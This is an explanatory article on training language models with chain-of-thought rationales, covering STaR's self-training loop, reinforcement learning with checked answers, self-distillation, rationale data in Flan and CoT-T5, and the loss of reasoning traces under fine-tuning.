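# Training language models on chain-of-thought rationales: STaR, Flan and distillation

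## Before March 2022: reasoning steps in prompts and in human-written training data

Training a language model on chain-of-thought rationales can improve its answers to questions that take several steps. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or first write out the steps that lead to the answer, which are called a rationale, or chain of thought. Users can request a rationale in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Developers can also put rationales into the training data, so that the model writes them without being shown how each time.

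Three ways of training language models on chain-of-thought rationales emerged in 2022. In STaR, from March, a model trains on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches a correct answer. Between October and December, researchers added rationales to Flan, a large mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, and also trained small models on rationales written by large ones. All three methods built on earlier work that put reasoning steps in prompts or trained models on steps written by people.

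### Chain-of-thought prompting

In few-shot prompting, a user places a few solved examples before a new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each example is usually a question and its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a rationale between the two in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

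In their opening example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version includes the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 ...", and 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to produce a rationale without any examples.

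The benefit depended heavily on model size. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The figures come from a later revision of the paper by Wei and colleagues that includes Google's PaLM models.

| Model | Parameters | Answer-only examples | Examples with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
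| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that rationales hurt most models below 10 billion parameters and that gains appear at around 100 billion. These figures are rough. The 62-billion PaLM model tripled its GSM8K score, though it lost a little on two other arithmetic sets, and the 8-billion model gained slightly on four of the five sets. Even so, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, took the 10-billion figure as the reason for trying to train small models instead of prompting them.

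Small models wrote fluent rationales that made no sense. They often failed even when they only had to repeat the demonstrated steps with new symbols. They were also weak at arithmetic, and many of their outputs rambled without reaching an answer.

Wei and colleagues tested whether a rationale helps only by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. When they had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model write a row of dots in place of the steps, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, no better than with answer-only examples. It scored 6.1% when the rationale came after the answer. The content of the steps therefore mattered, and the steps had to come before the answer.

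They also read 50 of the same model's rationales that had ended in a correct GSM8K answer, and nearly all were sound. They warned against extending this finding to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where a model can much more easily reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The warning matters for any method that judges a rationale by its final answer.

### The tests

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MultiArith and SVAMP are easier sets of word problems. MultiArith problems need several operations, and SVAMP questions vary in structure.

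*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Crowd workers received several concepts that have the same relation to a source concept, and wrote questions that single out one of them. One question is about where a person who wants company might go, with "populated areas" as the correct answer and "desert" as a wrong one.

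StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them. One example is the title of the paper that introduced it, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021). To answer, a model has to work out that it needs the dates of Aristotle's life and of the laptop's invention. The average question needs about three steps, according to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023).

ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of tasks from the larger BIG-bench collection, chosen because earlier models had done poorly on them.

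### Fine-tuning with and without a rationale

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the parameters. A developer takes an already trained model and trains it further on chosen pairs of an input x and a target text y. The model assigns a probability to each token of the target, given the input and the tokens so far, and the product of these is the probability of the whole target, p(y|x). Training raises that probability by reducing a quantity known as the loss:

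loss = −log p(y|x)

If the model gives the answer "11" a probability of 0.1, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. When y is only the final answer, training with this loss is direct fine-tuning.

With a rationale r before the answer, the target is longer and the loss becomes

−log p(r, y|x) = −log p(r|x) − log p(y|x, r)

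The term −log p(r|x) falls as the model gets better at writing the steps, and −log p(y|x, r) falls as it gets better at predicting the answer from the question and the steps. Magister and colleagues give the tennis-ball problem as a training example, with the question as the input and the working plus "The answer is 11" as the target. Once the text has reached "5 + 6 =", the number 11 is easy to predict. The difficulty is now in writing r, which divides the problem into smaller parts.

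A drawback of training on rationales is that they make up most of the target's tokens, so most of the loss comes from how the steps are worded. The loss also favours the one rationale in the training data, although other solutions may be just as good.

### Ordinary distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on targets produced by a larger one, the teacher, usually because the larger model is too slow or expensive to run. In the simplest version, the teacher labels a set of examples and the student trains on these labels. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for direct fine-tuning and this kind of distillation, since the only difference is whether a person or a teacher model supplied the label y.

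A student can also copy the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A bare label, "BMW", leaves this information out. To bring it out they softened the probabilities. If the network gives class i a score zᵢ, its probability is

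qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution so that the small probabilities have more influence. The student then minimises −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ are the teacher's softened probabilities. If the teacher puts all its probability on one class, this is the ordinary loss again.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a large "teacher" network made 67 test errors and a smaller "student" made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one parameter, using the test set to choose its value, the student recognised 98.6% of the test 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

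Ordinary distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers, but not on reasoning steps. Training students on a teacher's rationales became a line of research only in late 2022.

### Steps written by people and by programs

Researchers had been training models on human explanations for several years by then, and at first the effect on accuracy was small. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels in SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs with the same three-way task as ANLI. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

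A network that predicted the label and then explained it reached 83.96% accuracy, against 84.01% for the same design without explanations. Accuracy fell by about two points when one network wrote the explanation first and a second network predicted the label from that explanation alone. But in a hand-checked sample of 100 test pairs, the share of correct explanations rose from 35% to 50%, and to 64% with a stronger architecture. Part of this rise may come from model selection, because Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first network for its label accuracy alone.

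In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to explain the correct answers to CommonsenseQA questions. They fine-tuned a language model on these explanations, and it then generated new ones without being given the correct answer. A separate classifier used the question and the generated explanation to choose an answer. On an early version of the test with three choices per question, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%.

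The gain disappeared on a harder version with five choices, where the classifier scored 55.7% with generated explanations and 56.7% without any. Human explanations, supplied in training and withheld at test time, raised the score slightly, to 58.2%. Rajani and colleagues found that the generated text often contained the right answer but the classifier failed to use it.

Results were much clearer in arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 problems with solutions in ordinary language. The team hired contractors to write the problems and solutions, and told them to explain as much of their work as possible. Other workers then re-solved every problem, and the team fixed or dropped any where the answers disagreed. In a further check of a smaller sample, the answers still disagreed on 1.7% of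 problems.

A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on the written solutions, and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer. This directly compares the two losses above on the same problems, using a model smaller than the size at which prompting was thought to help.

Cobbe and colleagues were not optimistic about fine-tuning alone. Using a straight-line extrapolation that they called naive, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems if the training data stayed the same. *TinyGSM* (2023) later reported 81.5% for a model of only 1.3 billion parameters, using better data: problems and Python solutions generated by GPT-3.5. A second model, a verifier, picked the best of its attempts.

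A program can write the reasoning steps for a task that follows a known procedure. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) called such steps a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained with a scratchpad learned the task, and larger ones did better on nine- and ten-digit sums. Models trained on answers alone failed completely on these longer sums.

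Scratchpads also raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. For predicting the output of Python programs, the scratchpad was a line-by-line record of the program's run. With only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model was right on 5.1% of test tasks, against 10.3% for a model that predicted the output directly. With 17,000 more programs, which a language model wrote and a Python interpreter ran, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3% and the direct model fell to 5.1%. Long target outputs seem to need a lot of training data before they improve accuracy.

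In a small experiment, Nye and colleagues trained models on addition with a scratchpad and then trained them again to answer directly. The scratchpad training did not significantly improve their direct answers. In this case, at least, the steps helped because the model wrote them out at test time.

### The shortage of rationales

By early 2022, there were good reasons to train on rationales, but few were available. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Human-written rationales are expensive, and nobody could commission a new set for every kind of problem. Programs can write rationales only for problems with a known general solution method, such as long addition, and no such method exists for commonsense questions.

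Few-shot prompting needs only a few rationales, but Zelikman and colleagues observed that it generally does much worse than direct fine-tuning on a large dataset. In the polynomial experiment, for example, a 137-billion-parameter model prompted with four scratchpad examples scored 20.1%, lower than the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers alone. GSM8K is an exception. The largest prompted models easily beat the 5.2% scored by a directly fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model, but few people could run the largest models.

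Questions with known answers were plentiful. Nye and colleagues had already suggested using them to train a model by letting it write any steps and rewarding it when the final answer was correct.

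## March 2022: STaR trains a model on its own correct reasoning

In March 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a training method based on this idea. It needs a trained language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few questions with written rationales, typically ten. The model writes the other rationales itself and trains on those that reach the known answer.

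### The training loop

Each round of STaR has five steps:

1. The developer puts the worked examples in front of every question in the dataset, and the model writes a rationale and an answer for each.
2. If the answer is correct, the question, rationale and answer go into the training set. This is answer filtering. Nobody checks the rationale itself.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the developer marks the correct answer in the prompt and asks again. The model now writes a rationale for an answer it has already seen, which is called rationalization. A second filter drops any rationale that still ends in a different answer.
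4. The developer removes the mark, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the question without help.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything that passed the two filters.

The fine-tuned model then writes the rationales for the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising. Each round starts training from the original model to limit overfitting, so improvements carry over only through the training data.

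In one of the worked examples for rationalization, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market, and the grocery cart is marked "CORRECT". The rationale is that the answer should be where groceries go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense for holding them. With several such examples in the prompt, the model writes a similar argument for whichever choice is marked.

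Without rationalization, questions that the model cannot solve never enter the training set, so the loop stalls once the model has learned all it can from the questions it can solve.

### Filtering as a reward

STaR approximates a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. Here the reward is 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the known answer y, and 0 otherwise. The total expected reward over the dataset is

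J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

where the model samples each rationale r̂ᵢ and answer ŷᵢ from p(r, y|xᵢ). J is the number of questions that the model can expect to answer correctly. To increase it, training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ|xᵢ) ]

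The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so samples with wrong answers have no effect. Samples with correct answers contribute the gradient of log p(r̂, ŷ|x), as in ordinary fine-tuning on the rationale and answer. Filtering by answer is therefore equivalent to using a 0/1 reward.

STaR is an approximation because it uses the model's most likely continuation instead of random samples. It also takes many training steps on the same batch, so after the first step the samples no longer come from the model being trained.

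Rationalization changes where the rationales come from. An unaided model samples from p(r|x), while a model that sees the answer samples from something close to p(r|x, y). By Bayes' rule,

p(r|x, y) = p(r|x) · p(y|x, r) / p(y|x)

This distribution favours rationales that make the correct answer likely. If only one unaided rationale in a thousand reaches the right answer, a developer would need about a thousand samples to find one, but perhaps only one or two if the model is shown the answer. However, the training set then contains text that the model would rarely have written on its own. STaR gives these samples full weight, although an exact estimate of the gradient would give them very little.

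### Results with a 6-billion-parameter model

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
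| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a directly fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger and scored 73.0%. The STaR scores may be slightly high because they come from the round that did best on the development set.

The result also depended on the worked examples that the researchers had left in front of each training question. Without them, STaR with answer filtering alone scored 60.9%, about the same as direct fine-tuning. Adding rationalization raised the score to 69.9%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 3.7 points when the examples were included.

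On GSM8K, STaR scored 10.7%, almost double the score of direct fine-tuning but only about half of what Cobbe and colleagues had achieved by fine-tuning another 6-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions. The comparison with a model 30 times larger doesn't extend to this benchmark. Rationalization added only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. Knowing the final number seems to help the model write a calculation much less than seeing the correct choice marked helps it write an explanation.

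STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on addition after 16 rounds, using scratchpads as the rationales, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without steps. GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and one round with rationalization raised this to 32%. Without rationalization, the model generally had to learn sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

Twenty crowd workers also ranked rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one. They preferred STaR's rationales to human ones by an even wider margin, but the human ones, collected by Rajani and colleagues, included entries such as "The only answer that makes sense". Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good rationales are hard to collect from people.

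### What answer filtering lets through

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, solves 500 by sound reasoning and guesses on the other 500. With five choices per question, 100 of the guesses will be right. The filter then keeps 600 rationales, one in six of which rests on a guess. With two choices, 250 guesses pass, making up a third of the 750 rationales kept. If the answer is a free-form number, as in GSM8K, almost no guesses pass.

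More attempts per question make this worse. If the model has ten independent tries at each five-choice question and one correct try is enough, about 446 of the 500 guessed questions enter the training set instead of 100. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing rationalization with sampling at higher temperatures, which makes the output more varied, but the resulting models were worse than those trained with answer filtering alone. On addition, the scratchpads became nonsensical.

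Some of the rationales that reached correct answers gave no real reason for them. One, for a question about what someone might get from learning about science, only restated the question and added that "Learning about science would increase knowledge". Another stated that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that a small dog would be barking up a tree.

The filter is even weaker for rationalization, where the model can pass it by copying the marked answer. In some experiments the researchers included marked questions in the training data, and the model apparently learned that the marked answer was always right. One question was where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model's rationale supported the airport, but it gave the marked answer, "train station".

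STaR also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues expected STaR to struggle with two-choice questions too, and left open how to filter out bad reasoning on them.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Generative Reward Models*, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which of two responses was better. The labels they trained and tested on came from an AI model's feedback. Before this training, the model agreed with the labels 67.75% of the time, and STaR with answer filtering alone left agreement almost unchanged at 67.4%. Agreement rose to 73.9% when they also used the rationales that led to wrong judgments, with a loss that raises the probability of a good rationale relative to a bad one.

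Another remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that a method that trains only on correct samples gets better results when it also filters them by the quality of their steps. This requires a reliable way to score individual steps, which STaR did not need.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Later methods kept STaR's reward and dropped most of its approximations. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The current model writes a group of solutions to each question, and a program checks the answers. Solution i, with reward rᵢ, then receives the score

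Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct solutions score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the question has no effect.

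Unlike STaR, GRPO trains on new samples that the current model writes throughout training, and it also learns from failed attempts. But it shares STaR's original limitation that the model learns nothing from questions it never solves.

Researchers disagree about how much training on incorrect samples helps. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, a close relative of STaR that also trains only on correct samples. Unlike STaR, RAFT draws several samples per question and continues training the current model instead of returning to the original. On three mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.3% with RAFT and 56.3% with GRPO. A version of RAFT that corrects for slightly outdated samples reached 56.1%.

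Training on successes alone was faster than GRPO at first, but the model's outputs soon lost variety and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also found that questions on which every attempt fails can harm training in simpler reinforcement learning methods, and that much of GRPO's advantage over these methods comes from ignoring such questions.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and report a result such as their sum. For the filtering method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 192 solutions to each training problem in a single round before training, then trained on the correct ones. It scored 66.9%, no better than the untrained model's 67.3%. GRPO scored 77.8% on the same problems, and led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets.

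This is partly because filtering favours easy questions. On a training set with equal parts easy, medium and hard problems, only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions were for hard ones. Most of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard problems.

When Chaudhry resampled from the improved model, for three rounds in all, the filtering method closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO had resampled 300 times. RAFT also resamples throughout training, which may be why it came so close to GRPO in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues. The rest of Chaudhry's gap could come from learning from failures or from more frequent resampling, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

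GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not enlarge the set of problems it could solve. With 64 tries per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample and the GRPO models solved about 96%. These results come from one synthetic task and one small model, so they are weak evidence about larger training runs.

Answer filtering is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose developers trained specialised versions with GRPO, sampled outputs from them, and used the filtered outputs for fine-tuning.

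### Rationales written with the answer in view

One objection to rationalization is that its rationales are justifications after the fact. A person who knows the answer can write a tidy argument for it without knowing how to find it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this as a mismatch between training rationales, which come from p(r|x, y), where the answer y is given, and the rationales the trained model has to write from p(r|x), given only the question x.

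STaR's results count against the strongest form of the objection, because rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA and sped up learning on addition. However, STaR used rationalization only on questions the model had answered incorrectly, and the resulting rationales made up about a tenth of the final CommonsenseQA training set. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge entirely on rationales written with the answer already given. The judge matched their best model on the kind of data it had trained on, but did worse on new tasks than the model without this training.

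Kim, Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). They used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write two sets of 800 correct responses to mathematics problems, one unaided and one with a full solution in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the same model separately on each set. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 54.79% to 51.04% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.21% after training on the others. On MATH500, a larger and easier set, its score fell from 92.19% to 90.93% with the unaided responses and to 65.52% with the others.

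All the training answers were correct, so answer filtering could not have prevented this. In an earlier test, Kim and colleagues had found that unaided responses averaged about 13,000 tokens and 182 words such as "wait" and "maybe". Responses written with the solution in view averaged about 1,900 tokens and 9 such words. The model had learned to write confidently, and it expressed doubt and checked its steps less often. When the researchers penalised these words during GRPO training, responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less.

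In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued that textbook solutions leave out the exploration that led to them. They proposed applying STaR's loop to entire searches, including dead ends, whenever the final solution is correct.

The harm depends on how much of the solution the model is given. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning trace from the solution and left only its short final write-up, the model's responses stayed almost as long and as tentative as those it wrote without help. STaR's hint is only the answer, which contains even less information. STaR's rationales on CommonsenseQA were also only a few sentences long, so they had little exploration for a hint to remove.

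Peng and colleagues also found a large loss, but its cause is less clear. They gave a large model 100,000 general user questions with finished responses, had it write the missing reasoning, and fine-tuned smaller models on the result. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, probably in part because the training data contained little competition mathematics. In a smaller experiment, training on such rationales scored 44.0 on a test of general requests, only slightly below the 45.2 from training on reasoning written without seeing the response.

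Telling the writing model not to reveal the answer did not help. The rationales shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the answer had more influence on the choice of each token. Peng and colleagues measured this influence by how much less uncertain the model was about the next token when it could see the answer. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan" or "backtrack", then fill it in worked better. Training on rationales from a model specialised in this format gave 44.2% on AIME 2025, recovering about 30% of the loss.

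### Using the answer only to grade

Alternatively, the model can write its attempt without seeing the answer, and a second copy that is shown the answer can grade the attempt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation. The student copy sees only the question x and writes an attempt ŷ. The teacher copy has the same starting parameters but also sees a reference solution s. It writes nothing. At each position n in the attempt, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. The loss, averaged over the N tokens of the attempt, is

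(1/N) Σₙ D( p(·|x, s, ŷ before n) ‖ p(·|x, ŷ before n) )

where D measures the difference between the two distributions. STaR gives every token in a rationale the same reward, 0 or 1. This loss provides a separate signal at each token, even when the final answer is wrong.

On three competition mathematics tests, self-distillation raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO raised it to 37.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% before training, 64.8% with self-distillation and 64.0% with GRPO. The scores for trained models are the best from any point in training. At the final checkpoint, the larger model scored 63.4% with self-distillation, slightly below GRPO's best. Self-distillation required far fewer generated tokens than GRPO, but training beyond 100 steps could make accuracy collapse.

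Kim and colleagues tested a similar method on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. The problem remained even though the model wrote its own attempts, because the teacher's probabilities still favoured the confident style of a writer who knows the solution. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) likewise reports that moving a student towards such a teacher made its responses shorter and reduced exploration without improving accuracy.

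The method works well when the test problems resemble the training problems. In chemistry, it beat GRPO with much shorter responses on a dataset with only six main types of question. Kim and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt help mainly on unfamiliar problems.

What the student copies may also matter. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained the student to match the teacher's attention (how strongly the network draws on each earlier part of the text) as well as its token probabilities. Across three model sizes, this raised average accuracy on competition mathematics by 5 to 8.4 points over matching token probabilities alone, and it avoided the decline they saw with that simpler method.

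## October to December 2022: reasoning data in Flan and in small models

STaR trains a model on one kind of question at a time. In October 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google used rationales much more broadly by adding them to Flan, a collection of data for instruction tuning. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

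### How Flan mixes in rationales

The 2022 version of Flan has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples, most of them from earlier collections. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) count only nine datasets with rationales; the other 1,827 tasks have only answers. The nine include GSM8K, StrategyQA, e-SNLI and ECQA, which explains the answers to CommonsenseQA questions.

A template turns each dataset entry into a training example. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes three types. Zero-shot templates contain an instruction and a question. Few-shot templates also include two, three or five solved examples. Chain-of-thought templates, with or without solved examples, ask for the reasoning steps, and their target text contains a rationale as well as the answer. Templates also vary in wording and layout, and some multiple-choice templates leave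 out the list of options.

The training loss is therefore −log p(y|x) for most examples and −log p(r, y|x) for a few, and the prompt indicates which kind of output to write. Making just 5% of the templates few-shot clearly improved zero-shot answers, and adding 10% zero-shot data improved few-shot answers. Longpre and colleagues had expected this variety to lower a small model's scores in each format.

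### What the rationales add

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of the rationales by training a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a public Google model, with and without them. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy, then few-shot accuracy, in percent.

| Test | Full Flan mixture | Without rationale data |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks from the training mixture | 73.8 / 74.8 | 73.3 / 73.2 |
| Five reasoning sets, with rationales | 35.8 / 34.1 | 28.8 / 24.6 |
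| MMLU | 50.3 / 52.4 | 47.5 / 46.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 26.2 / 39.3 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with rationales | 33.9 / 35.2 | 18.2 / 12.0 |

The largest drop is on BIG-Bench Hard with rationales, but this score fell sharply whichever ingredient the researchers removed. It was 15.7 / 13.0, for example, without the tasks that swap questions and answers. The five reasoning sets are better evidence of an effect specific to rationale data. Their zero-shot average fell by 7 points without that data, and by less than 4 when the researchers removed any other single ingredient. However, three of the five sets share their questions with Flan's rationale datasets, so this average partly measures practice on familiar material.

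In another experiment, every source had equal weight in the mixture. Removing the rationales lowered the reasoning average from 41.4% to 29.1%, but MMLU only from 47.3% to 46.8%. Accuracy on tasks from the training mixture rose from 64.9% to 65.6%. The rationales therefore had little benefit outside reasoning tests here, and the larger MMLU loss in the table may depend on how the developers weighted the sources.

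### Rationales for a thousand tasks

Even with this data, small Flan models did better without writing rationales. On BIG-Bench Hard, Kim and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 34.06% with rationales and 37.14% without. It often wrote no rationale when asked to think step by step, so they forced it to write at least eight tokens. They blamed the imbalance in the training data between nine tasks with rationales and 1,827 without.

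Longpre and colleagues' zero-shot scores show the opposite, with 33.9% for rationales and 26.2% for direct answers. Their rationale score agrees with Kim and colleagues', but the direct scores are 11 points apart. For multiple-choice tasks, Kim and colleagues took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so bad formatting could not lower its score. This may explain much of the difference.

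To correct the imbalance, they had OpenAI's Codex model write rationales for 1,060 Flan tasks. They sorted the tasks into 26 groups and wrote six to eight worked examples for each group. The prompt showed Codex the correct answer before it wrote the rationale, as in STaR's rationalization, because this improved the results. They then dropped rationales that did not contain the answer, were too long or were repetitive, which left 1.84 million rationales.

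These filters do not check a rationale's logic. One rationale in the collection explains that a "triple loop" is three loops in the air, which is option D, but then says, "Since this is what A means, D should be chosen as the correct answer."

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on the collection and called the result CoT-T5. The table gives accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

| Model | With rationales | Direct answers |
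|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 34.06% | 37.14% |
| CoT-T5, 3 billion | 38.40% | 36.18% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 38.57% | 40.99% |
| CoT-T5, 11 billion | 42.20% | 42.56% |

After training on the extra rationales, the smaller model scored higher with rationales than with direct answers, though its direct-answer score fell by about one point. The larger model improved at both, and its direct answers stayed slightly ahead. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. The 11-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% with rationales and 31.2% without when tracking three objects as people swapped them, but 55.4% with rationales and 75.0% without when deducing the order of three objects from clues.

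The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Training on 10,000 rationales from all 1,060 tasks gave better results on BIG-Bench Hard than training on 180,000 from the original nine.

### Losing the habit of reasoning

Too much answer-only data can also weaken reasoning a model has already learned. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning smaller models on non-reasoning and commonsense data lowered their accuracy on mathematics. The fine-tuning also sometimes made their rationales less faithful, meaning that the written steps reflected less of how the models reached their answers.

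The problem is easier to see in reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before each answer. Most data for adapting a model to a new task has no traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions with short explanations and answers. In two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a complete trace fell to 0% while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss.

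The loss also spread to other subjects. After chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems and solved 80% overall. It solved 98% of the problems with a complete trace, which implies that it solved only about 53% of the rest. The model could still reason well but did so less often, although the problems without complete traces may also have been harder.

Developers can represent a missing trace with an empty pair of markers or leave the markers out, and this choice affected the results. On chemistry, Llama-R1-8B kept complete traces in 71% of responses with empty markers and in none without them. Qwen3-8B, however, did better on GSM8K without the markers.

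One remedy is to leave the empty trace out of the loss, so that training does not reward the model for skipping its reasoning. Twist and colleagues found that this preserved far more traces in three of the models, which still learned chemistry. Training on traces from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, worked very well for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B, but left Olmo-3-7B with complete traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems. The main experiments used one training dataset and 256 test questions per benchmark, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

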